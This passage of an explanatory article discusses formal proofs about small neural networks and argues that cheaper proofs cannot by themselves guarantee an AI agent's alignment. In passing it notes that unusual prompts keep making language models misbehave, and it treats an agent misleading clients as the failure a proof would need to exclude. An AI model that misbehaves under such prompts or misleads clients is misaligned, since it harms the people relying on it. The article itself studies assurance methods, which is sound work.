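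Later studies extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers on a clock face and explained a layer that earlier work had treated as a black box.

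The main obstacle to larger networks is that real weights never exactly match the algorithm used to explain them, and the leftover differences look random. Suppose 10,000 of these differences each push the result up or down by 1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 100. A proof can't rely on that cancellation without checking it, so it may have to allow for a total of 10,000. With many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is useless.

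### Why cheaper proofs don't prove alignment

Even if a model could write any proof for a dollar, the firm would still have no formula that expresses "never misleads a client" for the model to prove.

The claim is also probably false for today's language models if it covers every possible input, because people keep finding unusual prompts that make them misbehave. A better prover cannot make a false claim true, though it might find the counterexample sooner. A weaker claim, such as that the agent misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million, may well be true. But to state it formally, someone has to specify how likely each input is, and nobody knows what clients will write next year.

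Even a true and well-stated claim may have no proof short enough to find. If the agent's good behaviour depends on millions of small weights that follow no pattern, there may be no structure that would make a short proof possible. AI could help by finding better explanations, or by training networks whose workings are easier to explain.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would replace the network with ordinary code that captures what the network has learned, and then prove things about that code. Vericoding makes the proofs much more realistic than they were in 2023. But the plan still depends on extracting the network's knowledge as code, and nobody has done that for a general assistant.
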